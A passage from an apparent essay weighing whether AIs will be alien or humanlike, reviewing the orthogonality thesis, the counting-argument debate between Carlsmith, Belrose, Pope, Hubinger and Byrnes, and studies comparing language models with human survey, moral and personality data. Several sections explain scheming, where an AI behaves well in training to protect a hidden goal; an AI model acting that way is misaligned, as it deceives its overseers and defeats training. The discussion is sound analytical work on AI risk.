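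*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, says the central thesis of their book is that AIs produced by anything like today's training methods will be "fundamentally alien entities" with preferences very different from ours. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, separately states a similar premise, that people will soon build and deploy many misaligned agents, meaning roughly AIs with goals their makers did not want. The paper adds that "misaligned" has to mean something much stronger than it usually does if this premise is to support a forecast of humans losing power. Both are claims about what people will build, and the size of the space of possible minds isn't evidence for them.

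### What the trillion-bit argument can prove

Yudkowsky warns that a claim about all trillion-bit minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. A claim that at least one such mind has some property has just as many chances to be true, because one example is enough.

These "chances" aren't probabilities. Suppose that only one design in 10^100 is kind to humans. Two to the trillionth power has about 301 billion digits, and dividing it by 10^100 removes only a hundred of them, so there would still be an enormous number of kind designs, even though almost every design would be unkind. The same would be true with "kind" and "unkind" swapped. The argument gives us good reason to think that both sorts are possible, but we can't infer from it which sort people will build.

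Yudkowsky accepts this, at least in his more careful statements. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, he calls the argument from size "exceptionally generic", since it would work equally well for any property of a mind. He also writes that the thesis doesn't address whether a human researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips. He concludes from it that people could build a nice AI, and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice anyway. *Mind design space is wide*, a shorter version on the explanatory website Arbital, uses a billion yes-or-no design choices instead of a trillion bits, and allows that we can still ask what *most* minds are like. *General purpose intelligence*, another defence of the orthogonality thesis, also treats it as a claim about which agents can exist.

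The size of the space of possible minds can't guarantee that a given kind of mind exists. A sceptic on Arbital compared the argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. There are infinitely many, but a theorem rules this out for all of them. The sceptic suspected that theorems might also restrict the goals of minds with great cognitive power. Yudkowsky has a better argument against such restrictions, which doesn't depend on size. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An AI that simply wanted paperclips could work it out in the same way.

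### Twenty traits

The toy case used for the weak premise shows how much depends on where a mind is located among possible minds. With a standard deviation of 1 for humans and 10 for other minds, a randomly drawn mind had a probability of about 0.16 of falling within two human standard deviations of the average on any given trait. The probability of doing so on all of twenty independent traits is 0.16^20, or about one in 10^16. Someone who drew a million minds every second would expect to wait about 300 years for one that did.

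Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the method people use to build AI copies human traits closely enough to put the AI within the human range on all twenty. The probability of a humanlike AI is then 5 per cent plus 95 per cent of one in 10^16, which is practically 5 per cent. If the standard deviation of other minds were 100, the chance of a random draw succeeding would fall to about one in 10^36, but the answer would still be 5 per cent. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of copying would add ten million times more to the probability than the one-in-10^16 random draw.

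The example makes two simplifications. First, it ignores that an AI only as typical as a random person would often be unusual in some way. Only about 39 per cent of people would be within two standard deviations of the average on all twenty traits, so the answer would fall to about 2 per cent. Second, it treats the traits as independent, which real traits aren't. If a single underlying cause determined all twenty, a random mind that was humanlike on one would be humanlike on the rest, so 16 per cent of random draws would be humanlike on every trait.

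I made up neither figure from evidence about AI, and nobody could: the 5 per cent is an assumption about engineering.

The map does not show how likely copying is. Anyone predicting what AIs will be like has to argue from facts about how people build AI that the chance of copying is low, if they expect alien AIs, or high, if they expect humanlike ones.

### Possible AIs and AIs that people could soon invent

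In 2012, when LessWrong readers revisited Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, one of them distinguished the AIs that are possible from those that people could soon invent. He wrote that there is practically no limit to the possible AIs, but that a few tens of thousands of researchers will produce only a finite number of them, which might still be scattered over a large region of the space of possible minds. Another reader wondered whether these AIs would overlap much with the minds that evolution could produce, and could think of no compelling argument either way.

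The same discussion turned to whether anyone would ever run programs that simulate people being tortured. One reader thought we needn't worry, because such programs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Another replied that the size of that fraction has almost nothing to do with the odds. A torturing AI would exist because somebody chose to make it, or because somebody trying to make a friendly AI made a comparatively small mistake. The reply is right, and it also applies to kind AIs, which may be a tiny fraction of possible minds but are more likely to exist because people are trying to build them.

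The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's comparison with the petunia. He argued that two AIs could have less in common than a person and a petunia, so "AI" is not a natural class and asking what AIs will do is a trick question. This is plausible for possible designs. In the toy case, two random minds are about 14.1√k apart on k traits, while each is typically only 10.05√k from a human.

But suppose that every company uses similar methods, and that the resulting AIs have a standard deviation of only 2 around a point ten units from the human average on every trait. Two of these AIs would be about 2.8√k apart, while a person and an AI would be about 10.2√k apart. The AIs would be alien to us but similar enough to one another to form a class, so studying one would help us predict the next. Whether the petunia claim holds for the AIs that people build therefore depends on how varied the builders'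 methods are.

### The dispute over counting arguments

One way to get a location premise is to use a counting argument, in which we infer that something is likely because there are more ways for it to happen. Here, the argument is that most possible minds are unlike us, so whichever one we build will probably be unlike us.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a counting argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had described in a report on scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training because this helps it achieve some hidden goal later. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

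Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning leads to an obviously false conclusion about neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. About 10^430,096,561 functions, or complete tables of answers, get those 992 problems right, and nearly all of them get most of the other problems wrong. If training picked one of these at random, the network would almost never learn to add. But networks do get unseen problems right, and larger networks, which can represent even more wrong functions, usually do better.

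Belrose and Pope point out that networks can represent the wrong functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the others. They were also usually close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a probability of one half.

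*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick the line at random. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. In the same way, we get different answers about AI if we choose at random among goals, behaviours or settings of the weights.

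In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces the mistake to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and compares it to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that a working protein could almost never arise by chance, because so few possible proteins work. But the protein that detects green light is about 96 per cent similar to the one that detects red, so evolution didn't need to find it from scratch. People likewise build new AIs from what they already have, mostly human data and earlier AIs.

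This is a little unfair to the 2008 essay. Yudkowsky explicitly warned there against generalising over all minds, and Gyges concedes that the size of the space might only have been meant to show what is possible. Gyges has better evidence in a 2013 text, in which Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences would do nothing we would find worthwhile. That is probably true, but it matters only if the way people build AIs in some way resembles choosing preferences at random.

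### What the replies rescue

Carlsmith agreed that his argument wasn't rigorous, but he defended counting as a way to reason when we know very little. Suppose that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he once went out of his way to find Mexican food should change our minds, but learning that he recently went golfing shouldn't change them much, even if the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith thinks the success of neural networks at addition is like the golfing. For it to count as strong evidence against schemers, we would have to show that whatever steers training away from bad adders also steers it away from schemers.

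I think he is right about that much.

Bob's tastes can easily outweigh the number of restaurants of each kind. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and he has no preference, the probability that he ate Chinese food is about 91 per cent. If he is instead 100 times as likely to choose any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one, the probability that he ate Mexican food is about 91 per cent. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, but refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify a number that low.

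Steven Byrnes raised a more serious objection to the comparison with addition. A network that can't add gets the training problems wrong, so training changes it. But an AI capable of scheming would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, because that is the best way to protect the goal, so training couldn't favor one goal over another. Byrnes acknowledged that this depends on the AI already being able to plan and deceive well. He also accepted that if scheming can be ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

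A commenter under the post on Bertrand's paradox defended counting by arguing that, although we may not know the right way to choose at random, friendly goals will be rare under almost any way that doesn't have human wishes built into it. The post's author replied that the commenter was making a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, he said, hardly any would produce one with legs, because most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet it isn't very hard for selection to produce legs. He accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people train AIs.

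The example doesn't show that kindness is as easy to select for as legs. We know that legs are easy to select for because evolution has produced so many of them, and there is no comparable record for very capable AIs. The commenter needs evidence that people's efforts to build human wishes into AI will fail, and counting cases in which nobody tries doesn't show this.

### Which distribution?

To use the map to forecast which AIs people will build, we need a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each mind or group of minds. The simplest is uniform over behaviours, so every possible table of answers is equally likely. The addition example shows that this distribution does not describe neural networks.

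Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied to Belrose and Pope that we should count programs instead of behaviours, because many programs can behave identically. If programs are 30 bits long and a rule needs only 10 bits, the other 20 can be anything, so 2^20, or about a million, programs follow that rule. Only one program follows a rule that needs all 30 bits. Counting every program equally favours the simpler rule by about a million to one. Weighting rules by simplicity, so that each extra bit halves a rule's probability, gives the same result. So a network that learns to add is unsurprising, since the rule for addition is much shorter than a table of 100 million answers.

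For neural networks, the equivalent is to count settings of the weights. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the settings that fit the training examples also do well on new ones, so picking one of them at random would work about as well as training. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on small networks that sort images into ten categories. Among the settings that got every training image right, they estimated how many reached each level of accuracy on new images. Nearly all of these had close to the same accuracy, so a random pick would almost certainly have about that accuracy too. Ordinary training generally did better, but its advantage tended to shrink as the number of training images grew from 30 to 600.

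This supports counting weights more than counting behaviours, though the networks had at most about 152,000 weights, each limited to two values. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a way to extend the idea to language models by estimating how likely a network with randomly drawn weights is to behave almost exactly like a given trained model. But estimating this for an existing model is different from counting all the weight settings that would give a future AI human motives. One of Hubinger's critics objected that nobody understands the weights well enough to count them that way.

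Weighting possible minds by simplicity doesn't tell us where AIs will fall among them either. Byrnes noted that the simplest possible goal, perhaps something like "blackness", would be nothing like ours. Belrose and Pope objected that "simple" is ambiguous, because the same goal can have a short description in one language and a long one in another. If we choose the language so that likely things have short descriptions, calling a goal simple only restates that it is likely.

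The amount of training data also affects what a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. The learner has to describe its rule once, and also record whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and leaves half a bit unexplained per example, while a more accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves a tenth of a bit. The accurate rule saves 0.4 bits per example, so it makes up for its extra 990 bits after 2,475 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as this account predicts.

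If a network is trained on enough human writing, it should be worthwhile for it to represent human traits in detail, even though they are complicated. This is a reason to expect the AIs that people build to be more like us than random minds are. But a network can represent a trait without having it. For example, Yudkowsky's imagined paperclip maker models the people it deals with but feels nothing for them.

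The remaining option is to get the distribution from the training process, by looking at what particular data and methods produce. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay mentioned an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. Nobody could have predicted this by counting goals, because countless strange goals would also have fitted the new games. The AI was far too simple to scheme, though, so the result doesn't answer Byrnes.

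Evidence of this kind concerns particular traits, and a training process can copy some human traits and not others. In the toy case, an AI that matched us on nineteen traits and had its twentieth drawn at random would be humanlike on all twenty about 16 per cent of the time. If the twentieth trait was concern for other people, the nineteen matches would make the AI easy to talk to, but they would not make it safe to trust.

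## How far language models lie from the range of human variation

The AI that learned to go right instead of collecting a coin was not trained on any human writing. Language models, the AIs that people use most today, are neural networks that companies train to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text, and then to give answers that people approve of. If this process copies human traits, language models should lie much closer to us in mind design space than most possible minds do.

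Researchers can check part of this by giving language models the same value surveys, moral scenarios and personality tests that they give people, as they have already done. To calculate the ratio in the weak premise, we need to know how far apart humans' answers are from each other and how far a model's answers are from a human's on the same questions.

Human variation can be measured between two countries, two samples of the same population, or two individuals. The same model can look alien in one of these comparisons and ordinary in another.

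### Compared with whole countries

In 2023 many researchers were reporting that AI gave "human" answers. Atari, Xue and colleagues replied in *Which Humans?* (2023) that people differ greatly around the world, so it matters which humans an AI resembles. They used World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries on topics such as religion, family, trust and politics. They asked OpenAI's GPT each question 1,000 times, to match the size of a country's sample, and compared its answers with people's on 262 variables.

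GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain and Germany. They were furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's. The correlation across 49 countries was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship.

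A test of thinking style gave a similar result. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in Western countries tend to pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. GPT's answers were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Atari and colleagues suspect that language models resemble some populations more than others because most of their training data comes from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, or "WEIRD". They summarise this as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". If they are right, models do pick up some human characteristics from training. We would have no reason to expect a mind drawn at random from the space of possible minds to agree more with the Dutch than with Ethiopians.

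But GPT was also partly outside the human range. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to the main dimensions along which answers vary, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth. It was closest to Western countries but not typical of them.

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) used the same survey to compare four small open models with people in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. He put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences over 143 questions. On this measure, the distance between two countries ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

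When Libovický had the model Mistral reason before each answer and sampled its answers many times, it was 0.022 from the Americans, about the gap between two Western countries. When he took only its single most likely response, it was 0.188 away, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. The measured distance between a model and Americans therefore depends on how the researcher prompts the model and selects its answers.

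Libovický also looked at how answers go together. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He measured how strongly every pair of answers was correlated, across people and across repeated runs of a model, and compared the two patterns. The distance between two countries' patterns was 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between a model's pattern and people's was 1.1 to 2.1. When Mistral did best on average answers, this distance was 1.62. Its answers were right on average but correlated too strongly with one another, as if it were imitating a stereotype.

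*Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) found a similar contrast in mental imagery. It compared how vividly people in Florida, London and Poland said they could imagine things. The ratings had a similar structure across these populations. Language models failed to reproduce it, even though the researchers had matched the models' overall vividness scores to people's.

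Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with responses to two international surveys. The language of the question changed the model's answers, but not in ways that reproduced the moral differences between countries. Its answers were closest to those of people in WEIRD countries.

### Compared with a second sample of people

Countries differ in culture, so a model could be closer to Americans than Iranians are and still be unlike any group of Americans. A stricter test is to survey two samples of the same population and check whether the model is as close to the first sample as the second sample is.

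*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares the gap between a model and people with the gap between two matched human samples, using an experiment on affordable housing. It measures each gap by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two sets of answers to match. Across 18 subgroups based partly on political party and housing tenure, the two human samples were 0.098 apart on average. The model Qwen was 0.561 from the human sample, so more than half its answers would have had to change. Qwen's gap was larger than the gap between the human samples in all 18 subgroups.

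Much of the 0.561 distance could come from a lack of variety in Qwen's answers. In a related comparison, they typically varied only about a tenth as much as people's. If half of a group supports a plan, half opposes it, and a model says "support" every time, the distance is 0.5 even though half the group gives the same answer. Qwen's opinions may therefore be less strange than the distance suggests, but Qwen is a poor stand-in for a population.

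Even a comparison with a second group of people can mislead when the human samples are small. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scored language models and a second group of 100 real people on how well they matched the survey answers of a first group of 100. The second group scored 0.99 for matching the distribution of answers, and no language model scored above 0.90. But for matching the correlations between answers, the second group scored 0.73 and the best models scored 0.78. Overall, eight model set-ups scored higher than the average second human sample.

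These results don't show that the models are more human than humans, because correlations among only 100 people are noisy. Two real groups can produce different correlations, and a model can score better than a real group by giving smoother answers. Libovický's human samples had between 1,200 and 3,036 people, which may partly explain why the countries in his study resembled one another much more than his models resembled any of them.

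### Compared with another person

The weak premise is about individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured how far answers lay from the average answer expected from people with the same description. The average squared distance was 0.808 for real people, 0.829 for Google's Gemini and 0.773 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

If individual quirks are independent, squared distances from a common average add up. Two people with the same description are then typically √(0.808 + 0.808), or about 1.27, apart, and a person and Gemini are √(0.808 + 0.829), or about 1.28, apart. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a ratio of 0.99 for Gemini. The same calculation gives 1.01 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.14 for the imaginary minds in the toy case. On these questions, a language model playing a person is about as far from a real person as another person of the same description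 is.

However, a ratio near one is less impressive than it sounds. A machine that always gave the average answer would have a ratio of √2, or about 1.41, because everyone is closer to the average than to a typical other person. Gemini and GPT-5-mini were each closer to the average than the matched person was in only about 36 per cent of cases, partly because each model's answers were shifted as a whole.

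The models were also playing a part, and playing Hamlet convincingly doesn't make an actor like Hamlet. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker might easily complete a survey in the character of a retired nurse from Ohio. The result does show that the models contain a lot of information about how people answer.

Language models' information about human variation is mostly about groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested models on two large social surveys. When asked for a group's whole spread of answers, the models almost matched the real one, but when asked to predict a particular person's answers, they never did better than a simple baseline and usually did worse.

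### Personality tests

The best recent evidence on models that aren't playing somebody else is about personality. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the models to answer as AIs and ran each questionnaire five times in English and five in Chinese.

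Shao and colleagues had human data for one of the questionnaires, which measures the Big Five personality traits. On extraversion, the models' scores overlapped well with people's. On agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, the models' scores were generally higher than people's and varied less. The models therefore fell inside the range of human personalities but filled only part of it.

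Other questionnaires gave similarly flattering results. Most models scored high on impartial concern for others, and low on wanting to dominate, enjoying cruelty and making excuses for wrongdoing. Kimi-K2 scored highest on wanting to dominate. Shao and colleagues attribute the common pattern to how companies train models, and warn against treating it as evidence of human traits.

The models also gave no usable answer to 13 per cent of items, even after up to five attempts. The figure was 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 27 per cent for items on emotional stability. Some of the missing answers were refusals or badly formatted replies, and others were replies that the question didn't apply to an AI. This is a problem for a distance measure because a missing answer adds nothing to the score, yet a mind that has no answer to "do you get upset easily?" may be further from us than one that answers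 "never".

A questionnaire also measures only what a respondent says, and Libovický points out that surveys assume people's answers reflect what they do. Someone who says that men should do their share of the housework will presumably sometimes act on that belief. We can't assume this of a language model, which may endorse a value when asked about it directly and then write something that conflicts with it.

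None of these studies gives both distances for what a mind wants for its own sake, the trait that matters most for predicting indifference. Shao and colleagues come closest with agreeableness, but that score measures how kind respondents say they are.

### One model asked many times

Researchers often ask one model the same question many times and treat the answers as if they came from many people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated a person's ability after sentences containing "only" or "even". It gave the highest possible rating on every trial with "only". It reproduced the general human pattern but almost none of the human variety. The researchers had set its randomness to a level often assumed to produce humanlike variation, but randomness makes little difference when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

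Combining models doesn't necessarily reproduce human variation. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a verbal fluency task, in which people list words that begin with a given sound or letter. Many models produced about the right number of words, but none varied as much as people did. The researchers then used a randomly chosen model to simulate each participant, and the mixture still varied much less than people did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, ahead of newer models from the same company, so newer models don't necessarily vary more.

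*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured 67 features of language in five kinds of text. The models generally varied less than people in four of the five kinds, but more in spoken conversation.

A model whose answers vary little is easier to place on the map, because the answers form a small cluster. That cluster could still lie inside or outside the human range. The answers of a hundred copies of one ordinary accountant, for example, would form a small cluster inside it.

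### When people notice a change and models don't

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier study's finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. The researchers suspected that the model did well because the scenarios resembled its training data. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal, and asked 374 Americans to rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

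The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur. Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to make a language model behave like a person in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by training Llama 3.1 further on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They claimed it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

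On the old versions, every model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. On the new ones the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. All that extra training on human responses had not made Centaur more humanlike than plain Llama on this test. The average ratings for a few scenarios show what went wrong:

| Old version | New version | People, old → new | GPT-4o-mini, old → new |
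|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing a lift before an elderly neighbour gets in | … an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | … for its key | 3.4 → −0.5 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
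| Setting traps for stray cats | … for rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

All four models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may well notice the mosquito. But for any model, a high correlation on familiar questions is not enough to show that it will agree with people on unfamiliar ones.

The ratio of distances barely reflects this failure. Schröder and colleagues published averages and standard deviations for all 30 scenarios, so we can calculate the ratio for GPT-4o-mini. On the old versions, two people's ratings of a scenario are typically 2.28 points apart, and a person's rating is typically 1.90 points from the model's average, so the ratio is 1.20. On the new versions, the distances are 3.18 and 3.76, and the ratio is 0.85.

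Even when GPT-4o-mini has plainly missed the point, it is not much further from a typical person than another person is, because people disagree a lot about odd scenarios. When people rated the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners, the standard deviation was 2.93 on a scale eight points long. The model's rating of 3.81 was less than two standard deviations above the average, so plenty of people presumably gave similar ratings.

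Unlike people's ratings, GPT-4o-mini's changed little when the meaning of a scenario changed. In 26 of the 30 scenarios, its average rating shifted by less than one point. Over all 30, the shift averaged 0.42 points, against 2.20 for people. The model's ratings are humanlike individually but not as a set. A measure that averages over questions misses this, much as an average over a hundred traits hid one man's lack of empathy.

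### Whether models resemble one another

Yudkowsky argued that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. We can test this for today's language models. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 models from five families. For each prompt, they had 50 answers from each model and about three from different people. They used another AI to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were, with identical answers scoring 1.

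Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657 when they came from two people, 0.750 when they came from two different models, and 0.857 when they came from the same model. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight pairs all included one of two tiny models that tended to write gibberish in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people were more alike than models.

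The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which might make them look alike. For answers from the same model, Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting the answers to 500 characters and by using other measures of similarity, and the gap between models and people remained. But they compared answers from different models with only one measure and without cutting them, so that result is less secure. They also tested only models whose weights are public.

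Models can be more alike than people are without being far from people, since they might all fall in the middle of the human range. To test whether models are closer to one another than to people, Schröder and colleagues compared models with models and with people on the same items. The old scenarios showed no difference because models and people all agreed. On the new ones, the correlations between models were 0.71 to 0.92, while those between models and people were 0.46 to 0.64. The highest figure is for Llama and Centaur, two closely related models, but even the two least similar models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people.

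This happened because the models made many of the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4o-mini's answer about the elderly mosquito would have predicted Llama's better than a person's answer.

Individual models still differ. About 84 per cent of the time, Shao and colleagues could tell which of their nine models had filled in a questionnaire, when guessing would have been right 11 per cent of the time. Two versions of Claude were nearly indistinguishable, while two versions of Gemini were clearly different. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* also found that models of the same family tend to use language in similar ways. But the companies use similar methods and data, and their models form a fairly tight group.

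### Unlike mechanisms behind like answers

A person and a language model may reach the same survey answer in different ways, as a child and a pocket calculator do when they add 7 and 5. Bowers and colleagues, whom Schröder and colleagues cite, object that Centaur isn't bound by the limits of human thinking, so it can behave in ways that no human could.

Besides comparing answers, we can compare which things people and models treat as similar. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) asked people which of two words was more similar to a third, and inferred the models' choices from the distances between words in their inner layers. Given "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but every model trained only to predict text chose "rat".

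*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison using sentences that included sarcasm and slang. The models' ratings of individual sentences agreed fairly well with people's. Agreement was much lower for the pattern of similarities among the sentences, where the models matched people less closely than people matched each other. Few other studies of how minds organise meaning include such a human baseline.

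In another respect, language models may be organised more like us than expected. According to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, we are unaware of most of our brain's activity, but a small part of it enters a "workspace", where we can talk about it, control it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the examples of a picture that pops into your head and a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. Your control of your breathing usually stays outside the workspace.

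In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have something that works like the brain's global workspace. Their tool finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words by measuring how much each internal state affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote a commentary on the finding, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discuss whether such a structure would make Claude, Anthropic's model, conscious.

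The finding doesn't measure how far models are from humans. Every typical person presumably has a workspace, so variation between humans gives no scale for the gap between a human and a model. Models also need not have copied the workspace from us. Any system that has to keep a few things in mind while it reasons might benefit from one, just as both birds and aeroplanes benefit from wings. An AI that wanted only paperclips would need to plan, and it could use a workspace to think about paperclips.

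## Whether empathy fails for AI on the weak premise

A paperclip maker with a workspace much like ours would still want paperclips. So likeness in one respect doesn't settle whether we can predict an AI by imagining ourselves in its place, and step 4 of the alien-AI argument is that we cannot rely on doing so. To test step 4, we need to know why your own reaction is evidence about anyone else's in the first place. (Step 4 concerns only this method: if people also predict one another with a theory of other minds, they can revise the theory to fit an AI.)

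### A sample of one

In a 1977 study, Ross, Greene and House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent!". Those who agreed guessed, on average, that about 62 per cent of students would agree, while those who refused guessed 29 per cent. The two groups couldn't both be right, and psychologists came to call this bias towards thinking that others are like oneself the "false consensus effect".

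From 1989 onwards, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that much of the effect is sound reasoning. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, compares the students to two people who want to know what proportion of the chips in a bag are blue. One draws a blue chip and the other a red one, so they should give different estimates. If one draw shouldn't change your estimate, neither should the next, and you would learn nothing from 100,000 draws. A student who agrees to wear the sign is like someone who has drawn one chip, herself. She didn't pick herself at random, but Dawes asks why she should be any less informative about Stanford students than the last student who was asked.

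Suppose you have no idea what share of people would choose X in some situation, so you treat every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If the share is s, the chance that you choose X is s, and the chance that you and the next person both do is s². Averaged over all the shares, s is 1/2 and s² is 1/3. So once you have chosen X, the chance that the next person does too is 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3.

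Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, get the same result with 101 urns of 100 chips, containing from 0 to 100 blue ones. Each urn is equally likely at first, with a probability of about 0.0099. After you draw one blue chip, the probability of the urn with 80 blue chips rises to 0.0158, and that of the urn with none falls to zero. The chance that the next chip is blue rises from 0.5 to 0.67. After k blue chips in n draws, it is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Treating their own choice as one draw, someone who chooses X should expect 67 per cent of people to do the same, and someone who refuses should expect 33 per cent to choose X. The Stanford students' guesses also differed by 33 points, but the exact match is probably a coincidence, since the students must have had some idea of how people feel about wearing signs.

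Your own reaction should soon matter less as you learn about other people's. Krueger and Clement told students about the Stanford study and then about one, three and finally twenty participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. After all twenty, by the formula, a student who would also have agreed should expect 22/23 of people to agree, or 96 per cent, and one who would have refused should expect 21/23, or 91 per cent, a gap of about four points. The actual gap between the two groups' estimates started at about 20 points and hardly changed. In another experiment, students guessed how many people would agree with each of 40 statements, and they overweighted their own answers even when they saw the right figure after every guess.

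Your own reaction is evidence of how others will react, but people tend to keep relying on it after they have better evidence. The same habit would mislead someone who had watched an AI handle a situation many times but still predicted its behavior by asking what they would do themselves.

### A mind with no known link to yours

The calculation assumes that you and the next person are balls drawn from the same urn. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) considers two urns instead. You could draw a thousand balls from your urn and learn nothing about an unrelated one, but if the urns are related, you might learn a lot from a single ball. An old objection to inferring other people's feelings from your own is that you have only one mind to go on. Sober replies that what matters is how strongly your mind is correlated with the other one, not the size of the sample.

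For a mind with no known link to yours, then, your choosing X changes nothing, and the chance that it chooses X stays at 1/2. If there is a probability q that the mind resembles humans in this respect, so that its choice comes from the same urn as yours, the chance is

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q/6.

With a q of 0.1 this is about 52 per cent, and with a q of 0.9 it is 65 per cent.
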